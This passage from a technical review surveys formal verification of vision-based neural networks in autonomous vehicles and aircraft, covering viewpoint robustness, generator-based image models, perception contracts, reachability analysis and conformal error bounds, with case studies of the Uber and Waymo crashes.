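Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, turned this into a verification method. For each pixel, they calculate how its value changes as the camera moves, and enclose the resulting curve between straight-line segments. A limit on how fast the value can change guarantees that the curve never leaves the enclosure, even between the points they calculated. The verifier receives these segments and the range of the camera's movement, which lets it tie all the pixels to roughly the same angle.

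On a classifier of handwritten digits, the method certified 76% of images for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5°, and none for turns of up to 10°. Training some of the networks to withstand small pixel changes did not make them robust to a change of viewpoint. For networks that classify German traffic signs, the method certified no images for any of the six kinds of movement tested, although 178 of those checks timed out.

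Durand and colleagues also tested a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified it on 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of 1°. From 500 metres away, a sideways shift of 10 centimetres moves the runway by only a fifth of a pixel if f is 1,000. These rates are low for a tool meant for pilots, although the network had no robustness training and an uncertified image isn't necessarily one on which it fails.

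The method's main limitation is that it assumes a flat scene. When a camera moves past a parked van, a pedestrian who was hidden behind it can come into view, and rearranging the old pixels cannot show her. Pure rotation is an exception, because the formula then works for scenes of any shape. The method also has to fill the strip that comes into view at the edge of the picture. For turns of up to 2.5° on small colour photos, 34% of images were certified with a black strip and 42% with a mirror image of the existing content.

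MetaRoom, a benchmark for recognising indoor objects, avoids the flat-scene assumption by using a dense three-dimensional scan of each room. Its designers calculated what a moving camera would see and gave verifiers the lowest and highest value of every pixel. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems in the 2026 competition, proving 93 and refuting 6.

The problem remains unsolved because the camera movements involved are so small. The camera shifts by on the order of 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. MetaRoom's pictures are 56 pixels wide, so with a 60-degree field of view such a turn moves the image by about 0.0002 pixels. A car braking hard can pitch by a degree or more, thousands of times as much.

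The ranges also discard the dependencies between pixel values that Durand and colleagues preserve. A proof is still valid because the ranges contain every real view, but a refutation is less informative because the counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together.

### Pictures from a generative model

For changes without a known formula, researchers can train a second network, a generator g, to draw the pictures. It takes a few numbers z and returns an image, and the verifier checks the two networks as one:

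for all z in Z, P holds for f(g(z))

In one set of problems in the competition, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that determine the rest of the scene, and produces an image of a car at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that whenever the input distance lies in a small range, the estimate stays in a slightly wider one. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of the 21 problems and refuted it for 12. On another set, in which a generator slants handwritten digits, it proved 64 of 72 and refuted the rest.

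Unlike a pixel ball, this approach supplies a correct answer for every image in the set, because the distance is one of the inputs. But that answer depends on the generator's accuracy. If someone requests a car at 20 metres and the generator draws it at 25, a network that outputs 25 fails the test even though it is right. A worse problem is that a proof covers only images the generator can draw. If the generator never draws a trailer with its lights off, the proof doesn't cover one, however many values of z it includes. Proofs about a whole moving vehicle have the same weakness when researchers build a generator into them.

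### Asking less of an object detector

An object detector returns a list of boxes with labels and confidence scores, and small changes in the picture constantly alter some of them. Requiring the whole list to stay the same would be too strict. The competition's simplified version of the detector YOLO divides the picture into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 845 in all. Its property is roughly

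for all x′ in X, there is a box b with label_b(x′) = c and confidence_b(x′) > t

where c is the object in the original picture and t is a fixed threshold. So at least one box has to keep naming the object, and it need not be the same box each time.

The 66 proofs that α,β-CROWN found for this property are a real achievement, but they don't cover everything a planner needs. The other 844 boxes may mark cars that don't exist, and the vehicle could brake for each of them. The property as Ladner and colleagues describe it also sets no explicit limit on where the box lies, and an error of a metre can place a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement. One could limit how far the box may move, but that distance would be measured from the detector's original box, not from the person.

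### Working back from a safe distance

Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, so Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers first specify what the whole car must do, such as keep a minimum distance from anything on the road. The engineers then work out what perception must deliver for the car to do that.

Rules at this level can be stated precisely. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes several groups that have translated traffic rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true. One group used a proof assistant to verify a rule about safe following distance. Other researchers rank the rules, so that a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a collision.

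A simple calculation shows how a requirement on perception follows. Suppose a car must stop at least m metres short of a stationary obstacle. It travels at speed v, takes τ seconds to react, and brakes at a rate a. It must begin to react at a distance of at least

D = m + vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a margin of 3 metres, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, D is about 42 metres. If perception can overestimate the distance by up to 2 metres, the car has to react when the estimate reaches 44 metres. So perception has to report every obstacle in the car's path by the time it is 42 metres away, and overestimate its distance by at most 2 metres. The car can then keep its distance without knowing whether the obstacle is a pedestrian.

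This is a large improvement, because people can measure distances. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about lanes. Specifying lane markings through the colours of pixels is unrealistic, but it is easy to require that

|s − ŝ|² ≤ r

where s is the car's true distance from the lane centre, ŝ is the network's estimate and r sets the permitted error. Engineers can then prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the estimate meets this condition.

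However, they can't give the condition itself to a neural network verifier, because the verifier works with the image and the network's output, and s is neither. Calculating s from the image would require a perfect lane detector. Mitra and colleagues therefore stress that such conditions are not input-output properties of the network and that network verifiers cannot prove them. A tester can check them on sample images from a simulator or an instrumented road, where the true position is known, but not on an ordinary road, where the car has only ŝ.

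The problem is worst when perception is the only source of information about an obstacle. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no estimate whose error can be bounded. A second sensor may help, but Seshia and colleagues consider it an open question when combining two learned components that each meet their specification makes the system more reliable. They also point out that splitting a proof into parts requires a specification for each part, and perception may never have a complete one.

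"Obstacle" is also hard to define. A car that keeps its distance from every object will stop for drifting leaves and plastic bags, which could be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. Even though the system-level rule doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, a person or a network still has to tell harmful objects from harmless ones.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, far more than the 42 metres in the calculation above.

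So the system met a simple requirement to detect obstacles in time, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the system changed its label for her several times and, because she was not at a crosswalk, did not predict that she would cross. Each change of label reset the tracking, according to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, so the system lost the record of her movement towards the car's path.

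In hindsight, the missing requirements are easy to write. The system should expect people to cross a road anywhere, and it should keep an object's past motion when the object's label changes. Checking local robustness would not have revealed either gap, because both concern a sequence of frames and what the software does with the labels.

Uber had, by contrast, deliberately restricted emergency braking. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking could no longer have prevented the collision but could have reduced the speed of impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake in that situation and to rely on the human operator, who was looking at her phone. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate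 safety culture as a contributing factor.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving, which the NTSB considered an added layer of safety. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told investigators its new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is reassuring only about this particular crash, because engineers who know what went wrong can nearly always make their software pass the same test.

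### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
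- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The damage score appears to be one way to separate objects that matter from those that don't. The pole's score was wrong, and neither the map nor a nearby object made up for the error. A proof that the planner avoids every object with a high score would have been correct but would not have prevented the crash.

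*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, suggests that the car could probably have driven straight down the alley without trouble, and that it crashed because it was also pulling over. The post asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The recall covers software and maps dating back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for more than two years.

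Waymo fixed the problem in about two weeks. It updated how the software responds to poles and similar permanent objects, and added hard road edges near them to the map. By 6 June, all 672 affected cars had both updates. Making both changes makes more sense than changing the score alone, because the software update reduces the reliance on a correct map and the map update reduces the reliance on a correct score.

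The requirements also omitted chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns collisions with these objects by cars running software released before 7 November 2024. In December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The law already set a rule for this situation, based on lights and an arm that any driver can recognise, but the cars did not always follow it.

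## Can a proof run from the camera to the motion?

Whether a car stops in time depends on many camera frames in a row, and each command changes what the next frame shows. To prove something about a whole drive, a verifier has to track every state the car could be in at each step, which is called reachability analysis. A state is a short list of numbers that describe the motion, such as the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. The reachable set at step k contains every state the car can reach in k steps from a given set of starting states.

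Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one step of the loop as

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, C(P(xₖ, eₖ)))

P is the camera, which turns the state x and the surroundings e (light, weather, other objects) into an image. C is the neural controller, which turns the image into a command, and D is the physics that determines the next state. The analysis goes through the loop in this order:

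1. Take a set of states, such as all distances from 30 to 30.6 metres combined with all speeds from 10 to 10.3 metres per second.
2. Bound the images the camera could show in any of these states.
3. Bound the commands the network could give for any of these images, using bound propagation.
4. Bound the states that any of these commands could lead to one time step later.
5. Start again from this new set.

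If none of the computed sets contains a collision, no drive from the starting set ends in a collision. The sets may be too large but never too small, so a collision in one of them is inconclusive.

### How the bounds grow

Suppose a car is p metres from the lane centre, its perception network estimates p with an error e of up to 0.1 metres, and at every step the car corrects half of the estimated offset. Then

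p′ = p − 0.5 · (p + e) = 0.5p − 0.5e

A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.55 metres after one step and keeps getting closer. A simple verifier might bound the offset and the correction separately, at 1 metre and 0.55 metres in either direction. Adding these bounds allows the car to be 1.55 metres out after the step.

| Step | True range of p | Range with separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
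| 0 | ±1.00 | ±1.00 |
| 1 | ±0.55 | ±1.55 |
| 2 | ±0.33 | ±2.38 |
| 3 | ±0.21 | ±3.61 |

The car is safe, but the computed range of its positions soon covers the neighbouring lane. The separate bounds allow a car on the far right to steer as if it were on the far left. Cai and colleagues call this one-step error.

They also describe a multi-step error, which comes from dividing the states into a grid of cells and rounding each reachable set up to whole cells. With cells half a metre wide, the correct range of ±0.55 rounds up to ±1, which is the range the verifier started with, so it never shows any progress. If the verifier computes two steps before rounding, it gets ±0.33, which rounds up to only ±0.5.

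### A generated runway

The verifier also needs a formula for every part of the loop. Physics provides one for D and the network's weights define C, but there is no formula for P. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that no established method models the range of images a system might meet in the real world. So researchers either train a network to imitate the camera or calculate the image from the geometry of a known scene.

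The best-known example of the first approach is TaxiNet, a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a small version of it. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B films the runway in the flight simulator X-Plane, and software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset p in metres and its heading error θ. The steering angle is

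φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and at a constant speed of 5 metres per second, simple equations give the next offset and heading.

To replace the camera, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that produces pictures with a second network that learns to distinguish them from the training pictures. The generator takes four inputs. Two are the state, p and θ, and the other two are latent variables, which have no assigned meaning but allow pictures taken at the same offset and heading to differ, for example in whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The team trained the GAN on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Because verifiers work best on plain ReLU layers, they then trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the first one.

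The generator and TaxiNet together form one network that takes four numbers and returns a position estimate, which determines the steering. Katz and colleagues divided the states into a 128-by-128 grid of cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell they computed the smallest and largest possible steering angles, then used these to find the cells the aircraft could reach next.

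They proved two properties. First, an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, up to 10 metres from the centreline, never leaves the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, which probably have too little room to turn. Second, any aircraft that starts within 10 metres of the centreline, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

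Both proofs cover every picture the generator can produce with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The original range was −1 to 1, but the team narrowed it after the first verification results showed that the generator often produced visibly faulty pictures near the ends. This is reasonable if no real picture looks like the faulty ones, but it also shows that the proofs depend on a choice about which pictures to include.

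Katz and colleagues measured how faithful the generator is by searching for the closest picture it could draw to each training picture at the same state. In the worst match from the generator they used, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Another generator, trained differently, seemed to draw only the gaps between centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered pictures containing a dash, and the verifier would not have detected the omission. The comparison used the same stretch of runway as the training, and the team left other weather and times of day for future work.

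### Following several steps at once

Cai and colleagues reduced both kinds of error on the same system. They analysed the generator, TaxiNet and the equations of motion as one unit (composition) to keep the link between state and steering. They then chained two control periods into one larger network and rounded to cells only at the end (unrolling).

From a single starting cell, the original method finds 55 cells the aircraft could be in after two steps. Composition reduces this to 40, and composition with unrolling reduces it to 25. Once the reachable set stops changing, the three methods give 661, 383 and 240 cells. The difference can determine whether a proof succeeds. On a grid with cells twice as wide and high, only the two-step method could show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

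The improvement increased computing time from 51 machine-hours for one step to 3,955 for two. The proof also depends on the verifier nnenum, because α,β-CROWN could not bound the tangent in the steering equation.

The second system is a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network chooses the braking force 20 times a second. The grid of 100 by 100 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

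Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time, not even a cell where the car is 60 metres away and almost stationary. At 0.3 metres per second, a car moves 1.5 centimetres per step, but the cells are 60 centimetres long. Each rounding therefore adds a whole cell in the direction of travel, until the computed car reaches the obstacle. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

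A controller that issues commands less often is easier to verify, because the car moves further between commands and rounding to whole cells matters less. Going from 20 commands a second to 10 cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, and going to 5 cut it to 3.5%. The slower controllers drove slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells respectively.

### What the latent variables stand for

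If a world model has latent variables, a verifier has to allow for every combination of their values at every step. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that this is harmful, because the values have no physical meaning and a wide range of them produces pictures no camera would take. Their deterministic world model has no latent variables and draws a single 96-by-96-pixel picture for each state. Training penalises errors in the pixels that most affect the controller, and any difference between the controller's commands on the drawn picture and on the original.

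They compared the new model with a GAN on a braking car and three standard control exercises. On all four, the new model's pictures were closer to the originals and the bounds were tighter. The computed range for the safety margin was 3.8 times narrower for the car and 69 times narrower for a cart balancing a pole. Even so, on average between 67% and 78% of the remaining excess came from bounding the picture and the controller, not the physics.

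The largest systems have four state variables. With 800 seconds of computing, Geng and colleagues left 8% of the starting states undecided for the cart and 56% for the car. The car's starting states covered only distances of 6 to 8 metres and speeds of 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and the analysis covered two seconds of its motion. Adding state variables takes much more computing because halving a cell in each of four dimensions produces 16 smaller cells.

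A model that generates one image per state also removes the variation that makes vision hard to verify. A cloud passing over the sun, for example, changes the image without changing the state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make this objection and propose keeping the latent variables but giving them a physical meaning. In their model of the braking scene, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can name, but not rain or other kinds of obstacle.

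They also improved the analysis. Their procedure first searches each cell for a collision by simulation. If it finds none, it computes which states the cell could lead to, splitting the cell where the bounds are loose. It also computes which earlier states could lead to a collision. If the two sets share no state, the cell is safe. The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells at 20 commands a second.

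| Pictures | Method | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN | One step at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Grey, from a GAN | Two steps unrolled | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Grey, from a GAN | Three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, from a GAN | Forward and backward (2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, from the sun-height model | Forward and backward (2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

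For the grey pictures, the backward analysis settled 3,774 cells, while unrolling settled only three. Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. Analysing the whole grid took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For the colour pictures, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells.

Most of the collisions are unavoidable. In this model the car can slow by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. If the generated pictures are accurate, this controller avoids a collision from nearly all the other states.

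That is doubtful for the grey pictures. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated pictures with frames from the driving simulator CARLA, using a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. The GAN's pictures scored 0.449, so the one complete result in the table concerns pictures that hardly resemble the scene. Some of the difference may arise because the GAN was trained on other frames, which are not public. The sun-height model scored 0.823 with about 29,000 parameters.

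The colour results also depend on a simplified perception network. The original uses attention, which is harder to bound. In ten hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with a network with attention that is as large as the original. The larger network is harder to prove safe but more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres, against 38 for the simpler one.

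### Calculating the picture

If the scene is known exactly, nobody has to train a generator. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the fact that a digital camera has a limited number of pixels, so a small enough movement doesn't change the picture at all. They describe the scene as a collection of coloured triangles. A corner at sideways position x₀ and depth z₀ appears in pixel column

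a = ⌊ l · (x₀ − x) / (w · (z − z₀)) ⌋

where x and z are the camera's position, l is its focal length, w is the width of a pixel on the sensor, and the brackets mean rounding down. As long as every corner stays in its pixel, the picture is identical. The camera positions for which this is true form an image-invariant region.

Within such a region the network always receives the same picture, so the verifier runs it once to get the exact command. The verifier then applies that command to the whole region, checks whether the region hits a triangle on the way, and divides the result into new invariant regions. This needs no neural network verification, so the network can be of any size or type.

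Habeeb and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns "safe" if and only if every flight from the starting region reaches the target without a collision. This is a stronger guarantee than the generator methods give, because the algorithm never returns "undecided". The proof assumes a fixed scene and a camera that always points the same way. It also assumes that the vehicle is a single point that moves exactly as commanded and makes some forward progress at every step.

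But the regions are tiny. With their example camera, a 25-millimetre sensor 1,920 pixels across, a corner 10 metres away stays in the same pixel column only while the camera moves less than 4 millimetres sideways. Even with a single corner in view, a starting area one metre square would contain more than 50,000 regions, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The team tested the method on a model of a road-following drone, and the basic algorithm worked in scenes of around 100 triangles. A second version groups regions that lead to the same command, which helps with more complex scenes.

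Real cameras also have noise, so two photos taken from the same spot usually differ in some pixels. On a real drone, the network would therefore not receive identical pictures throughout a region.

Geometric models suit runways because runways have standardised shapes and markings. In 2022, Ulices Santa Cruz and Yasser Shoukry presented NNLander-VeriF, which expresses the projection of a runway onto the camera sensor as a neural network. This network needs no training because its weights come from the camera's optics and the runway's dimensions. When it is joined to the landing controller, a verifier can bound the commands for every aircraft position in a region, provided the real picture matches the projection. Mitra and colleagues class this and the drone work as methods for a deterministic environment, in which each position produces exactly one picture.

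Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use such a model to build the perception network itself. The task is to work out a camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from a picture of a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign. The guarantee has the form

for all poses ξ in Ξ, ‖ξ − N(I(ξ))‖ ≤ ε

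where I(ξ) is the picture taken from pose ξ, N is the estimator, and ε is the permitted error. A network verifier cannot normally prove a perception error bound like this one, but here the geometric model supplies the missing link between the position and the picture.

The bound holds under several conditions. The camera must be calibrated, the whole object must be in view, and every pixel must be black or white. No more than a set number of pixels may differ from the ideal picture. Any two poses that produce the same picture must also be close together. A blank octagon breaks this last condition because it looks the same after a 45-degree turn, so the operating region must then exclude the ambiguous orientations.

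The guarantee covers all six numbers of the pose, but only for one flat object at a time. For scenes that contain other things, the team added a certified detector that finds the object first. In a test with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames, the estimator's error for a traffic sign stayed within the proved bound. The method is promising for runway markings and road signs, but it can't be used for pedestrians because they have no fixed shape to put into the model.

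### From generated pictures to real ones

The main objection to proofs that use generators is that an aircraft's camera captures real images, not generated ones. Cai and colleagues accept this and write that safety with the GAN "does not guarantee safety in the real world". They see the method as an addition to simulation and testing.

A proof could easily account for the difference between generated and real pictures if that difference had a known limit. In the lane example, the perception error is at most 0.1 metres and the car settles within 0.1 metres of the centre. If the network's estimate from a real picture differed from its estimate from the generated one by up to 0.2 metres, the total error would be at most 0.3 metres and the car would settle within 0.3 metres of the centre, which is still safe. But a proof needs the largest difference over all real pictures, and researchers can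 only measure the difference on a sample.

Geng and colleagues ran their systems with original and generated pictures from the same 20 starting states. On average, the paths differed by less than 1% of the range of the states in the three control exercises and by 4.5% for the braking car. Comparing paths is more relevant than comparing pixels, because a badly drawn cloud doesn't matter if the car brakes in the same way. But these are averages, and one badly drawn picture at the wrong moment could lead the proof to rule out a crash that can happen.

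The "original" pictures in these studies also come from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested their models only on simulated frames and that no formal guarantee connects the models to a camera. This leaves two gaps, one between the generator and the simulator and one between the simulator and the road. Habeeb and colleagues cite an experiment on the second gap, in which Daniel Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated drives on a test track. On the track, 93.3% of the drives that were safe in simulation were also safe, and 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe.

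Another response is to check the model again wherever the system will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces the camera and the perception network with a table that gives, for each true state, a range for the probability of each possible estimate. A verifier works out how likely the system is to be safe for all probabilities in these ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, engineers collect data there and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities still lie within the ranges. If this is unlikely, the old proof may not apply.

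This method models perception errors instead of images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) also avoids an image model. It estimates limits on the perception errors from sampled runs, and these limits hold with a chosen probability.

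## How do tests supply the assumptions that a proof needs?

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour. It takes half a second to react, including the wait for the next measurement, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

15 · 0.5 + 15²/(2 · 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

Let d be the true gap in metres, m the perception network's estimate of d, and e the perception error bound, a limit on how far m can be from d. If m is greater than 26.25 + e, then d is greater than 26.25 and the car can still stop. A car that starts braking before m falls to 26.25 + e therefore never hits the obstacle.

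This proof covers every possible gap without using any pixel data, but its guarantee depends on e. With e = 2, the car brakes at a reading of 28.25 metres. If the network overestimates the gap by 3 metres at that moment, the true gap is 25.25 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8 miles per hour.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, computer scientists prove that one part of a system guarantees safety as long as another part meets a stated assumption. They look separately for evidence that the assumption holds.

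The car industry's version of the braking rule is responsibility-sensitive safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It also covers a moving car ahead. The rule assumes that this car may brake at full force, while the car behind first speeds up for its whole reaction time and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate. Suppose both cars drive at 15 metres per second, the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car accelerates at 2 and brakes at 6. The gap must then be at least

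15 · 0.5 + ½ · 2 · 0.5² + 16²/(2 · 6) − 15²/(2 · 8) ≈ 15 metres

This is a rule about true distances, so a car that applies it to measured ones also needs a margin for error.

### Error limits that vary with the state

Using one value of e for all situations often makes the car brake earlier than it needs to. Suppose a network can be wrong by up to 5% of the true gap and measures gaps of up to 100 metres. A single limit would have to be 5 metres, so the car would brake at a reading of 31.25 metres. But when the true gap is 26.25 metres, the error is at most 1.3 metres, so the car could safely wait for a reading of about 27.6 metres.

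A perception contract can express such a limit. For every true state x, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the network may return. Mitra and colleagues describe two conditions it should meet. Conformance means that the network's estimate is in M(x) in every state and environment that the contract covers. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever estimate from M(x) the controller receives. Engineers can prove correctness with established methods for control systems, because it concerns only equations and ordinary code. They must check conformance on images for which they know the true state.

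Engineers can also learn the contract from data. In one approach that Mitra and colleagues describe, an optimiser searches only the contracts for which the safety proof succeeds and picks the one that best fits the recorded estimates. Suppose the braking controller is fixed and brakes at a reading of 28 metres. The proof then holds for overestimates of up to 1.75 metres at the critical gap, and the recordings show how often the network stays within that limit.

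If it exceeds the limit too often, engineers can improve the network, brake earlier or restrict the conditions of use. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the last option to aircraft that land by camera. The procedure starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and sun angles and removes some of them until the contract meets both requirements. Engineers can thus derive part of the operational design domain from data instead of choosing it in advance.

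A moving car has only an estimate of the true state, so it can't look up M(x). *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore trains a second neural network that takes an estimate and returns a limit on its error. If the error is at most 5% of the true gap, for example, a reading of 28 metres means the true gap is between 26.7 and 29.5 metres. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works backwards from the estimate to the possible true states. These limits also come from data, so they need testing too.

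Formal verification can supply part of the error bound e. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues calculate how far input disturbances can move a perception network's output, and use the result to prove the control system safe. But they measure that movement from the network's estimate on the undisturbed image, which may itself be wrong. If that estimate can be 2 metres off and noise can add half a metre, e has to be 2.5 metres, and the 2-metre figure still has to come from tests.

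Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that a contract documents what the rest of the system assumes and is not itself a guarantee. They also want perception components to report "unknown" when the conditions for a reliable estimate no longer hold.

### From recorded errors to a limit

Suppose a tester records one perception error on each of 99 stops and sorts the errors by size. Conformal prediction uses this list to set a limit on the next error. If all 100 errors, including the new one, arise in the same way, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With 95% probability it ranks among the lowest 95 and is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error, which serves as the limit.

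With N recorded errors and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Since k can't exceed N, a 95% limit needs at least 19 recorded errors, and with exactly 19 it is the largest of them. The argument works for a network of any size and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

The 95% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, with 99 new recordings each time. A tester who happens to record unusually small errors will set the limit too low. About one time in 40, a limit from 99 recordings covers less than 90% of future errors.

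A proof about a whole drive needs limits that hold at every step. If each of 100 steps had its own 95% limit and the errors were independent, all the limits would hold on only 0.6% of drives. Errors in successive frames usually aren't independent, but even then the probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities (the union bound). To keep the sum at 5%, each limit may fail with a probability of only 0.0005. The formula then requires at least 1,999 recorded errors for each step, and so at least 1,999 drives. With exactly 1,999 drives, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded there.

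Keeping only the largest error from each drive requires less data. Nineteen drives then give a single error limit that holds throughout the next drive with 95% probability. But a moment of glare can determine the limit for all 100 steps.

All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that the recorded errors and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Frames from the same drive usually violate this assumption, because neighbouring frames share lighting and road. Separate drives can satisfy it if the next drive comes from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones.

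An error limit measured in one kind of weather may not hold in another. Suppose that errors on dry roads follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that 95% of them are smaller than 2 metres. If rain doubles every error, only 67% will be within the 2-metre limit. The original calculation can't reveal this drop, and more recordings on dry roads wouldn't help. Including some rainy drives only partly solves the problem. If one drive in ten is rainy, a limit that holds on 95% of all drives may still fail on half of the rainy ones.

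Moving to another city or changing the controller can have the same effect. A car that brakes later sees more obstacles at close range, so its perception errors may differ from those on the recorded drives.

### Joining the limits to reachability analysis

Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. In December 2025, Geng and colleagues used this to get tighter limits on these errors through state-dependent conformal prediction. They divide the possible states into regions, record the largest error in each region on every run, and then compute a separate conformal limit for each region.

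The union bound now adds up failure probabilities over regions instead of time steps. If three regions share the permitted 5% equally, 59 runs through each region are enough. A reachability tool then computes the sets of states the system could reach with errors up to these limits. The system must stay inside those sets as long as the limits hold, which they do with at least 95% probability.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best, chose the regions using separate runs from those that set the limits. Using the same runs for both could fit the regions so closely to those runs' errors that the limits would be too small for new runs.

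Geng and colleagues tested the method on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to get up a hill while a network estimates its position from an image. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. For each system, they collected 4,000 runs and kept half for the final test. The comparison method sets a separate limit for each time step and adjusts the limits jointly instead of using a simple union bound.

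| System | Error limits | Total size of the reachable sets | Test runs within the limits | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | By time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Racing car | By time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets shrank by 21%, but the analysis took five times as long. Using only two regions made the sets larger than in any time-based version. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, but the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres.

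The team blurred the Mountain Car images to simulate degraded perception, and the network had not seen such images in training. But the recorded runs and the test runs contained the same blur. The experiment therefore shows that conformal limits can hold even when the network performs poorly. It does not show that they still hold if conditions change after the recordings.

### Counting how often each error occurs

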